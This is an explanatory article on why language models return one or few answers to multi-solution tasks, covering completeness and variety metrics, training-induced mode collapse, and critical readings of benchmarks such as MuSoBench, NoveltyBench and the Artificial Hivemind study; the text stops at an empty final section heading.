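# Why language models give one answer when a task has many

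## Tasks with many correct answers, and how a language model answers them

A language model is a program that continues text, and it answers a question one small piece at a time. Developers mostly judge it on questions with a single right answer, such as sums, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Many ordinary questions have more than one acceptable answer. A school can usually run any of several timetables without a clash, and a patient's symptoms usually fit more than one disease. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, go further and argue that it is hard to find a real-world problem, from routing traffic to designing hardware, with only one valid solution.

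A multi-solution task has more than one correct answer, and the goal is to give all of them or a varied selection. Models that are reliable on other tasks often do badly on these, either stopping after a short list or returning the same correct answer every time someone asks.

A small puzzle shows what is at stake. Given the numbers 18, 25, 16, 45, 48, 40, 38, 14, 22 and 8, find every subset that adds up to 62. There are five:

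{8, 14, 18, 22}, {8, 14, 40}, {8, 16, 38}, {14, 48}, {22, 40}

The puzzle comes from MuSoBench, a set of subset-sum and timetabling test problems from *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A short program can check all 1,023 non-empty subsets, so the complete list of solutions is certain.

### Listing every answer, or varying the answer

Here x is the problem, Y* is its solution set (all the correct answers), and Y is what the model returns. In the puzzle, x is the ten numbers with the target 62, and Y* has five members. For Guan and colleagues, the ideal outcome is Y = Y*, where the model returns every solution and nothing else. A response that gives {14, 48} and {22, 40} and says no others exist has found two of the five solutions, so its completeness, the share of Y* that it contains, is 40%.

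Now suppose that the user wants just one subset and asks again tomorrow, or that a thousand users each ask once. No single response is expected to be complete, so the responses are judged together on variety, which is how evenly the correct answers are spread over the solution set. Variety can be high or low even when every answer is correct. If each subset comes up a fifth of the time, five requests will turn up 3.4 different subsets on average. If the model gives {22, 40} nine times in ten and splits the remainder evenly among the other four, five requests will turn up about 1.5.

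Completeness and variety both mean getting more of Y* out of the model, but they are different problems for it. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference. When a user samples repeatedly, the model draws each answer y⁽ⁱ⁾ independently from the same distribution p(y | x). When the model writes a list, it draws the k-th answer from p(y⁽ᵏ⁾ | x, y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾). It can use the earlier answers to avoid repeats, though it still has to keep looking for new ones and stop at the right point. Across separate requests, variety can come only from random sampling, so p(y | x) must itself be spread over different answers.

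Someone has to decide when two answers to a task count as the same. {22, 40} and {40, 22} are plainly the same subset, but other tasks need a rule. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) presents ModeBench, a set of problems with multiple solutions. Its automatic checker reports whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. In an arithmetic game, two different ways of reaching the same number count as two solutions, while in graph colouring only a different colouring counts as a new solution. A looser rule could count a reworded answer as a new one.

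### How an answer comes out of the model

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, which is why the same prompt can lead to different answers.

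Spreading probability evenly over tokens does not spread it evenly over solutions. Suppose a model writes the subsets in ascending order, one token per number. Three of the five solutions begin with 8, one with 14 and one with 22. A model that picked evenly at each step among the numbers that could still lead to a solution would give {14, 48} and {22, 40} a third of the time each, and {8, 14, 40} only one time in twelve. To give every solution the same probability, it would have to choose each number in proportion to how many solutions follow from it, so it would begin with 8 three times in five.

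Temperature, T, is a setting that changes how evenly probability is spread across tokens before one is drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. When T goes from 1 to 2, two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1 move to 0.75 and 0.25. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Raising the temperature makes rare correct answers more likely, but it also makes wrong ones more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found that much of the probability taken from the likely tokens goes to invalid tokens, which are numerous but each very unlikely.

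Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. On the puzzle it might try 48, find that 14 completes it, and go on to 45, and any solution it finds can go into the final list. Guan and colleagues distinguish short chains from long ones. They get short chains by telling an ordinary model to think step by step, while long chains come from models whose training encourages them to explore and reconsider. The model samples its reasoning like any other text, so two requests can produce quite different reasoning and still give the same subset.

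### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage rewards something different. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by rewarding it for giving a high probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. When a question has several answers in that text, the best prediction gives each answer a probability close to its frequency there, so the probabilities may be far from even.

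Everything after that is post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to give example answers a high probability. If the example answer to the puzzle is {22, 40}, SFT makes {22, 40} more likely, and the other subsets tend to become less likely because probabilities add up to one.

In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two answers is better, and the language model is trained to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to do this straight from the pairs. When both answers are correct, a judge's mild preference for the shorter or tidier one can decide the comparison, so training can favor one correct answer over another even if the judge makes no mistake.

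In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own training answers. Developers sample several complete answers to a problem, known as rollouts, and an automatic checker typically gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable. All five subsets receive the same reward, and as d'Aliberti and colleagues point out, a solution receives the same reward on its thousandth appearance as on its first. A model that always answers {22, 40} therefore gets the highest possible reward.

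### Failing at one and not the other

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows the clearest split between completeness and variety. Jang, Kim and Lee told gpt-4o, an OpenAI model, to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the same distribution in a single call, it gave 0.7 and 0.3. Over five such tasks, the average distance from the target (0 is a perfect match, 1 is no overlap) was 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for a single call that listed examples or probabilities. The experiment shows that doing well in a single call does not guarantee doing well over separate calls. It does not show how much of a real solution set a model can list, because the prompt spells out the target and the single call needs little more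 than repetition. Also, gpt-4o is an old model.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model, to give one diagnosis for a described patient. Three separate samples from the trained model scored 0.62 for distinctness, where 1 means no repeats. When the researchers asked the model for three diagnoses in one response, it scored 0.99. The share of correct diagnoses was 0.62 for the samples and 0.67 for the list, so the list was more varied without being less accurate.

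How much listing helps depends on whether the set of valid answers is limited. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with prompts that asked for as many valid answers as possible. On 23 simple questions with fixed answer sets, such as naming a country in North America, the best model covered 96.9% of the answers. On open-ended requests from real chats, they scored the distinct answers by quality against an ideal set of the same size. The best model reached only 23.8% on these requests, and asking for one answer at a time gave 18.5%. The answers also got worse as the lists got longer.

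Some of the reported gains from listing are overstated. Troshin and colleagues had Qwen3 models solve school maths problems in several ways and measured the share of distinct calculation steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, listing raised this share from 35% to 64%. But the lists held 2.8 solutions on average, compared with 4.2 for separate samples, and a smaller set has less room for repetition. A third method, showing the model its earlier solutions and asking for one more, avoids this problem. It produced 4.9 solutions on average, and 80% of the steps were distinct.

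The reverse failure also occurs, in which a model's responses differ from one another but each is badly incomplete. Guan and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, using long chains of thought, to list every solution to each of their problems. On average, one response found 21% of the solutions to subset-sum problems and 10% of the solutions to timetabling problems. Pooling the lists from 32 responses to the same problem raised these figures to 51% and 50%. Measuring only how much the responses differed would therefore make the model look better than it was.

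### Why ordinary test scores miss it

A typical benchmark marks each answer right or wrong and reports the average. On the puzzle, {22, 40} gets full marks, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model could have found the other four correct answers or would ever give them.

When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its accuracy score doesn't show how little its answers vary. D'Aliberti and colleagues ran seven leading commercial and open models on the easier levels of ModeBench, where they answered 99.1% of questions correctly. Two correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time. The most varied of the small models in the comparison got 27% of its questions right, but its correct answers differed 57% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs without a mistake in 1,024 attempts, eight for each of 128 problems, but produced an average of only 1.16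 distinct colourings per problem.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in questions of general knowledge. Across ten requests to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the leading models they tested gave only Euclid's proof, though mathematicians have published about 200. Across 100 requests to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list. The 6% figure is a harsh measure because many physicists on the list are not famous, but the Euclid result is harder to dismiss. Kirsten and colleagues also distinguish the answers a model gives by default from those it gives when a user explicitly asks for alternatives, which most users do not do.

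The standard answer can still be a good one. Euclid's proof is enough for a student who wants only one. Giving only the standard answer becomes a problem when the person asking needs alternatives, or when very many people ask the same few models the same question.

### Where it matters

Puri and colleagues use the example of diagnosis. A patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen could have appendicitis or a kidney stone, and a clinician who has both in mind orders a blood count and a urine test to tell them apart. Several diagnoses are plausible here because information is missing, and the patient may have only one of the conditions. In the puzzle, all five subsets are correct at once. Both tasks still call for more than one answer, since a confident "appendicitis" may be the best single guess and still leave out the condition that the urine test would have caught.

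Scheduling can call for every valid answer or just one. A head of department may want every workable timetable, because the formal constraints rarely capture everything that matters, and other considerations can guide the choice among them. A person booking a meeting needs only one valid time, so the concern is the model's default solution, the correct answer it gives most often. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six openly available models calendar problems with several valid slots, and for five of the six the earliest possible time predicted the default. That may suit one person, but if everyone in an organisation books meetings through the same model, they will all be steered towards the earliest times.

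The main goal in searching for sources is completeness. A medical reviewer who pools the evidence on a drug needs every trial, since leaving some out can change the estimated effect, and a lawyer looking for precedents has a similar need. Unlike in the puzzle, no program can enumerate Y* for these searches, so a reviewer who receives twelve trials cannot tell from the list whether any are missing.

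## How completeness and variety are measured

A program can find all five solutions to the subset-sum puzzle, so scoring a model's list only requires comparing it with the program's list. Scoring gets harder when the model gives one answer per request, and harder still when nobody knows the full solution set.

### Scoring a list

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Recall is the technical name for completeness. With Y for the model's list and Y* for the solution set:

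precision = |Y ∩ Y*| / |Y|

recall = |Y ∩ Y*| / |Y*|

Y ∩ Y* contains the answers that are in both sets, and the bars mean "the number of". Exact-set match is stricter. It is 1 if Y = Y* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers the puzzle with {14, 48}, {22, 40}, {8, 14, 40} and {16, 45}. The last subset adds up to 61, so three of the four answers are right and precision is 3/4. The puzzle has five solutions, so recall is 3/5. Exact-set match is 0, and it would still be 0 if the model had found four of the five solutions and given no wrong ones.

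Precision and recall need to be read together. A model that listed all 1,023 subsets would have perfect recall but a precision below 0.5%, while a model that gave only {14, 48} would have perfect precision. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.67 in this example. Guan and colleagues avoid F1 in MuSoBench because a combined score would obscure the failure they want to isolate, that the model doesn't search far enough. Precision and recall can also move in opposite directions. Pooling 32 lists raised recall on the subset-sum problems but lowered precision from 86% to 73%.

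A model can also misjudge how complete its list is. Guan and colleagues let the model finish its answer and then ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. If the model in the example says 95, its confidence is 35 points above its recall. To summarise this over N problems, they sort the problems into bins by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |recall(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

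Here Bₘ is the m-th bin, and recall(Bₘ) and conf(Bₘ) are the average recall and confidence of the problems in it. With the puzzle as the only problem, ECE is 0.35. If the model also reports 95% confidence on a second problem and finds every solution, the bin's average recall rises to 0.8 and ECE drops to 0.15, although the model is still just as overconfident on the puzzle.

ECE ignores the direction of the error, so a model that claims 25% and finds 60% also scores 0.35. The score also depends on how the model interprets the question. The prompt asks for confidence in "the proposed answer", which a model could reasonably take to mean the correctness of the subsets it listed. Its confidence should then be compared with precision, where the gap is 20 points, and Guan and colleagues define a precision version of ECE too. But a user who asked for every solution and reads "95%" will probably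 think the list is nearly complete, so the recall version is closer to what can go wrong in practice.

### Scoring repeated answers

Now suppose that the model gives one answer per request and someone sends the same request K times. Let P be the probability that an answer is correct. Let q_c be the share of the correct answers that give solution c, and let B be the number of solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues start with two common measures. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of the K answers is correct, and distinct@K is the number of different correct solutions to expect among them:

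pass@K = 1 − (1 − P)ᴷ

distinct@K = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P × q_c)ᴷ]

The term (1 − P × q_c)ᴷ is the probability that solution c never comes up in K tries.

Three other measures use only the shares q_c, so they describe how the correct answers are spread, whatever the accuracy:

pairwise correct-mode diversity = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

effective number of solutions = 1 / Σ_c q_c²

normalized entropy = −(Σ_c q_c log q_c) / log B

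Pairwise correct-mode diversity is the probability that two randomly drawn correct answers are different solutions. The effective number of solutions is the number of equally common solutions that would give the same pairwise diversity. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next correct answer is. Dividing it by log B, where B is the number of distinct correct solutions, puts it on a scale from 0 (always the same solution) to 1 (all solutions equally often).

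Counting distinct answers mixes variety with accuracy. Suppose a problem has four solutions and two models each answer it eight times. Model A is right half the time, and its correct answers are spread evenly across the solutions. Model B is always right but gives the same solution 70% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an answer is correct | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shares of the four solutions among correct answers | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
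| Pass@8 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Distinct@8 | 2.63 | 2.71 |
| Pairwise correct-mode diversity | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Effective number of solutions | 4 | 1.92 |
| Normalized entropy | 1 | 0.68 |

Model A gives each solution with probability 0.125 per try, so in eight tries it finds an average of 4 × (1 − 0.875⁸) = 2.63 distinct solutions. Model B almost certainly gives its most likely solution at least once and finds each of the others with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, for an average of 2.71. By distinct@8, Model B is therefore more varied, even though it gives one solution much more often than the others.

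This matters most when researchers compare a model before and after training. Training usually makes a model more accurate, which raises distinct@K and can hide a drop in the variety of correct answers. D'Aliberti and colleagues therefore define collapse as a fall in pairwise diversity. Distinct@K is still the right measure for someone who can check answers and wants as many good ones as possible from eight tries, and that person is slightly better off with model B.

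The share-based measures have the opposite problem, since they don't reflect how often a model is right. A model that is right once in a hundred tries still gets a pairwise diversity of 0.75 if its rare correct answers are evenly spread. Hou and Tang therefore report the share of valid answers alongside variety whenever they compare ways of increasing variety. There is also little to measure when a model has very few correct answers, so d'Aliberti and colleagues compute pairwise diversity only when that number is above a minimum.

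Papers measure "diversity" on different scales, so their figures are hard to compare. Hou and Tang divide the effective number of solutions by B, the number of valid solutions, which gives model B 48%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues divide the exponential of the entropy by B, which gives 64%. Wang and colleagues use normalized entropy, which gives 68%. A model that always returns the same one of four solutions scores 25% on the first two scales and 0 on the third. Pairwise diversity cannot exceed 1 − 1/B, so a perfectly varied model scores 0.5 on a problem with two solutions and 0.8 on the puzzle, which has five.

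Small samples distort the results too. Hou and Tang send each request 32 times and note that this biases their measure downwards. A model that chose evenly among six solutions would score about 87% on average, because some solutions would come up more often by chance. Chance also inflates the share of the default solution. Even if all six solutions are equally likely, the most frequent one makes up about 26% of the answers, rather than 17%. Researchers therefore have to compare a default's share with what even sampling would produce at the same sample size.

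### When two answers count as different

For all of these formulas, someone must first group the correct answers by solution, and the grouping rule can affect the result as much as the choice of formula.

The simplest way to decide whether two responses give the same solution is to compare their final answers. This works when the answer itself is what the user wants, such as a subset or a timetable. It fails on a maths problem with one numerical result, because every correct response counts as the same solution, whether the model used algebra or geometry.

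Comparing the route to the answer avoids this. In ModeBench's arithmetic game, the checker turns each calculation into a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations where branches meet, and puts the tree into a standard form. Without that step, 3 × 8 and 8 × 3 could count as two solutions. Someone still has to decide which differences the standard form should ignore. For example, (2 × 3) × 4 and 2 × (3 × 4) have different trees, but most people would call them the same calculation.

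For Python problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues compare solutions by what they return. Renaming a variable therefore doesn't create a new solution, as intended. But two quite different algorithms that return the same values count as one solution, and changing a single returned value creates a new one. Under this rule, their Python problems average several hundred solutions each, so almost any model will seem to cover a tiny fraction of the set.

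Answers in prose are harder to compare, because no program can tell which solution a paragraph contains. One option is to count shared words, but then a reworded answer looks like a new one. Another is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Embeddings reflect topic, style and format as well as the idea, so two answers to the same question tend to score high even if they disagree. A third option is to ask another language model whether two answers differ. D'Aliberti and colleagues object that this adds a model call for every answer and makes the result depend on the judging model.

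In an early study that used model judges, *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed a model one or more known solutions to each of 400 competition problems and asked for a different one. With advice from mathematicians, they counted two solutions as different if they used different methods, substantially different intermediate steps or different assumptions, if one was more general, or if they clearly differed in complexity. Three language models judged the solutions. All three had to accept a solution as correct, and a majority had to find it new.

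Gemini 1.5 Pro got 70% of its solutions right, and the judges called 96% of those new. GPT-4o got 61% right, but only 49% of those counted as new. The gap is large, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the three judges, so it judged its own solutions. The complexity criterion is also loose, since a longer write-up of the same method could pass as new.

Ye and colleagues also report that, on average across ten models, 95% of the new solutions differed from every known human solution, and they take this as a sign of real originality. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because for 246 of the 400 problems the data set held only one human solution, which the model had already seen in the prompt. For those problems, any answer that differed from the one in the prompt counted as different from every known human solution.

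### When nobody knows the full solution set

A request for a riddle or a car recommendation has no list of correct answers, so recall has no denominator. Normalized entropy can't be calculated either, because it needs B. Pairwise diversity and the effective number of solutions can still be estimated from the model's answers if there is a rule for sorting them. Researchers can also ask people the same question and compare the model's answers with theirs.

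Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NoveltyBench* from 100 prompts they wrote to draw varied answers, such as "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die", and 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models, at temperature 1. They counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names didn't count as a new story.

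Standard word-overlap scores agreed poorly with people on this, so the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. The trained model compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group, and the answer either joins the first group that matches or starts a new one. The number of groups is distinct_k. Unlike ModeBench's distinct@K, it includes bad answers, so Zhang and colleagues add a second score that takes quality into account:

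utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if the i-th answer starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the answer's quality, rated from 1 to 10 by another model. The number p, set to 0.8, is the probability that a user who has read one answer asks for another, so later answers count for less. Ten different top-quality answers score 10, while ten copies of one top-quality answer score 2.24 because only the first counts.

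Many of the best-known models of the time were not far above that. GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers out of ten and had a utility of 3.27, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 and had a utility of 2.36. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most distinct answers, 6.74, but its utility was only 2.81, which means much of its variety was of little use. Gemma 2 2B gave fewer distinct answers, 5.66, but had the highest utility, 4.63. All 20 models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

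The benchmark's weak point is the trained model that sorts the answers. On 100 pairs not used in its training, its accuracy was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Sorting ten answers can take dozens of comparisons, and one error can merge two groups or split one. Large differences between models are probably real despite these errors, but small ones may not be.

To provide a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 hand-written prompts themselves. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Zhang and colleagues expected this group to understate human variety, since everyone in it worked or studied at the same institution, but its answers were still more varied than those of most of the models. However, this compares eight people with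 one model asked eight times, and as they point out, any one person would probably name the same car every time. Whether a model should answer like one consistent adviser or like a crowd depends on what users need, which a diversity score doesn't measure.

When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models they tested this way roughly matched the human group. A model that scores low on separate requests may therefore still be able to produce other answers.

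### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its reappraisal

The best-known evidence that models converge on open-ended questions comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chats and chose 100 of them for testing. They ran more than 70 models and described 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request. To see how similar the answers were, they measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.

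The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, though one might expect the most similar answers to come from a single model. In their most striking example, the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", the answers formed two clusters on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

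Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly with answers that the original team shared. They mainly object to the baseline, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired answers. Those pairs mostly respond to different requests, which makes a similarity of 0.8 look very high by comparison. For example, a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any writer who stays on topic, human or machine, will score above that baseline.

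A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.72 when they grouped answers by their embeddings and 0.70 when a language model labeled the idea in each answer. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a high score often reflects only that two answers respond to the same request.

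Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. The ratio is rough because the 61.2% seems to come from a chart of averages for each model and request, not of individual pairs. The new baseline also comes entirely from model answers, so it already includes any style that models share.

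The claim that the answers form two clusters holds up less well. A two-dimensional map captures only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings found from 4 to 52 groups per topic, so a cluster count means little without the method used to get it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had a language model record what each answer compared time to. In the original team's data, 90.2% of the answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The apparent two clusters were one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which is less varied than two equally common metaphors would have been. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which made it a favorable example for showing a lack of variety.

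The finding that the 50 closest answers came from eight models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The count would be 1 if the models were completely distinct and about 22 if they were interchangeable, but nobody has worked out what it would be for 25 writers with ordinary differences between them, all answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion that the solution must come from training. Jiang and colleagues had tested one alternative, the sampling method min-p, and it barely helped. But a reanalysis of the human ratings collected by min-p's own developers found no gain in variety in the first place. Rewording the prompt, such as by telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, did increase variety as measured by embeddings. In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as only a reference for scale, and training as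 one part of a broader solution.

The rewording test also gives a reason to be cautious about embeddings, which spread out much more clearly than the ideas did. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas only rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody has yet checked any measure of this kind against human judgments on the sort of requests, and at the scale, for which researchers now use it.

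The finding that models repeat themselves a great deal on open-ended requests has held up. Schaeffer and colleagues collected fresh answers from 15 models, some released in 2026, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, in line with the original result. Researchers still don't know whether models' answers to these requests are less varied than people's, and the warnings about human creativity depend on that being true. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd of human writers might favor that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on a crowdsourcing site, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

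## Why a model stops before its list is complete

A model that finds two of the puzzle's five subsets and then says there are no others has stopped searching too soon. Guan and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that the model settles early on a few lines of reasoning and then reports high confidence in a list that is far from complete. The model may instead run out of room or lose its place, because working through every candidate in writing is long and error-prone. If models simply stop too readily, a prompt to keep going should recover most of the missing answers, but if the search itself is the obstacle, it makes more sense to have a program do it.

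### How MuSoBench tests for complete lists

Guan and colleagues published MuSoBench in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. It has 1,000 timetabling problems and 700 subset-sum problems, each with a complete list of its solutions. To make a subset-sum problem, the generator draws a set of different whole numbers, picks a random subset and uses its total as the target, which guarantees at least one solution. For a timetabling problem, it gives each course a teacher and a list of permitted times and rooms. Two courses can't have the same teacher or room at the same time.

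In one small example, courses A and B share a teacher, course C has its own teacher, and each course has its own room. A can run at time 3 or 4, B at time 0 or 4, and C at time 3 or 4. The only possible clash is A and B both running at time 4, so three of the four combinations of A and B work. With two choices for C, that makes six valid timetables.

A backtracking program finds all the solutions by making one choice at a time, undoing the latest choice when it breaks a rule, and continuing after each solution until no options remain. The researchers then checked the problems by hand and sorted them into levels by number of solutions, such as 1 to 50 or 51 to 100, with 100 problems in each level.

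The experiment compared short chains of thought with long ones in three pairs of models: Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini. All date from 2025 or earlier. The prompt included an instruction to write out every solution without abbreviating.

With short chains, the expected calibration error against recall was above 78% in every model family, because the models reported high confidence but found few solutions. Long chains reduced the error by at least 18%. It fell to single digits for o4-mini but stayed above 56% for the two open models.

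As noted earlier, a model could take the confidence question to be about correctness rather than completeness, and this seems to matter for Qwen3-8B. Average confidence cannot be higher than average recall plus the calibration error. On subset sums with long chains, recall was 21% and calibration error was 68%, so the model's average confidence was at most 90%. Its precision was 86%, so if it was rating correctness, it was hardly overconfident. On timetabling, the same calculation gives at most 87% confidence against a precision of 55%, so the model may have been truly overconfident there, even if it was rating correctness.

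### Attempts to get more solutions out

Guan and colleagues tried several ways of getting the models to find more answers. They cut off long reasoning chains after a set number of rounds of reflection and made the model answer. With more rounds, recall rose and confidence fell. Changing the temperature made almost no difference to recall or calibration.

For short chains, adding the sentence "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the model's first answer markedly raised both precision and recall, but improved calibration only on timetabling. This is the study's best evidence that models stop before they have to, since the added sentence contains no information about the problem.

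Pooling the lists from 32 responses gave the largest gain, raising Qwen3-8B's recall to about 50% on both kinds of problem. But if every solution had a 10% chance of appearing in each response, the average for timetabling, 32 independent responses would find 97% of them. Either the responses tend to find the same solutions, or the model fails on some problems every time.

Another odd result is that pooling raised precision on timetabling from 55% to 74%, although merging lists usually brings in more errors. Picking the single response with the median confidence doubled recall to 20%. Both results would make sense if many individual responses contained no usable answer, perhaps because they ran out of space, and so scored zero. Guan and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

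Pooling lowered the calibration error on timetabling from 77% to 64%, but it also changed what the error measures. Recall was 50%, so overconfidence alone could account for an average gap of at most 50 points between confidence and recall. The pooled confidence must therefore have been too low on some problems. A plausible reason is that the pooling method bases confidence on how many of the 32 responses agree, so a correct solution that only one of them found gets a low score.

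### What happens when a model rechecks its list

The researchers also asked each model to recheck its answers. The model could either declare that nothing needed changing or write out the whole revised list. The table gives the share of correct solutions the model kept, the share of wrong ones it removed, and the newly found correct solutions as a share of the whole solution set.

| | Timetabling: kept | Timetabling: wrong removed | Timetabling: new | Subset sum: kept | Subset sum: wrong removed | Subset sum: new |
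|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, short chains | 43% | 65% | 0.19% | 15% | 16% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-8B, long chains | 53% | 82% | 2.50% | 76% | 94% | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, short chains | 7% | 99% | 0.01% | 70% | 95% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek-R1, long chains | 48% | 98% | 0.86% | 64% | 97% | 0.70% |
| gpt-4o-mini, short chains | 34% | 71% | 0.26% | 31% | 34% | 0.16% |
| o4-mini, long chains | 10% | 92% | 1.28% | 45% | 99% | 3.03% |

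Rechecking found few new solutions, at most 3% of the solution set and less than 0.3% with short chains. This wasn't always because the lists were already nearly complete. On timetabling, Qwen3-8B's long-chain lists held only about 10% of the solutions on average, and rechecking added 2.5%.

The other columns fit the researchers' interpretation less well. The researchers describe models with short chains as extremely poor at correcting errors, but DeepSeek-V3 removed 99% of its wrong timetables and 95% of its wrong subsets. These high rates don't necessarily show skill at correction, because a model that threw away its whole list would score 100%. DeepSeek-V3 also lost 93% of its correct timetables, and o4-mini lost 90%. A general request to check their work seems to have made some models replace or shorten their lists, including correct entries.

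### The cognitive-rigidity hypothesis

Guan and colleagues attribute these results to what they call cognitive rigidity. They propose that the layers of the network that do most of the reasoning settle on one line of thought too early. The model then explores little and finds nothing to suggest that its list is incomplete. On this view, long chains of thought help because they keep several possibilities open for longer.

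As evidence from inside the model, the researchers measured attention entropy in Qwen3-8B with short and long chains. At each layer, a language model gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much that token influences the next step. Attention entropy is high when the weights are spread over many tokens and low when a few tokens have most of the weight. Entropy in the two conditions became similar in the first ten layers. It was higher with long chains between about layers 15 and 30, and higher with short chains near the last layer.

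In the section that presents this result, the heading links low entropy in the reasoning layers to the condition with less overconfidence, but the text links it to the condition with more. The text matches the rest of the argument, so the heading is probably a mistake.

A bigger problem is that Guan and colleagues interpret high entropy as flexibility in the middle layers and as uncertainty in the last layers, and count both as support for the hypothesis. Length is also a complication, because the highest possible entropy over n tokens is log n, so a chain with ten times as many tokens has a higher ceiling however the model reasons. The paper describes no correction for this. Guan and colleagues also don't change the attention pattern to test whether recall changes with it, so the result is a correlation in one model with 8 billion parameters.

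The comparison between short and long chains has a similar weakness. Only the two Qwen conditions use the same weights. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were trained differently from the models they are paired with, so any gain may come from that training and not from the length of the chain. Guan and colleagues defend the design because it compares the two approaches as people use them. That is reasonable for choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether longer chains cause the gain.

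Some of the behaviour also suggests that models are not locked into their first answers. A locked-in model should repeat those answers when it rechecks them, but DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini dropped most of their correct timetables. Hou and Tang found that models can move on quite easily when asked directly for another answer. They gave four open models logic puzzles and then asked only for a different solution. By the second turn, the models had covered 56% to 75% of the solution sets. Each set had at most six solutions, so two different answers already cover a good part of one. Still, the result shows that models can find other answers after giving one.

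### The work that a complete list takes

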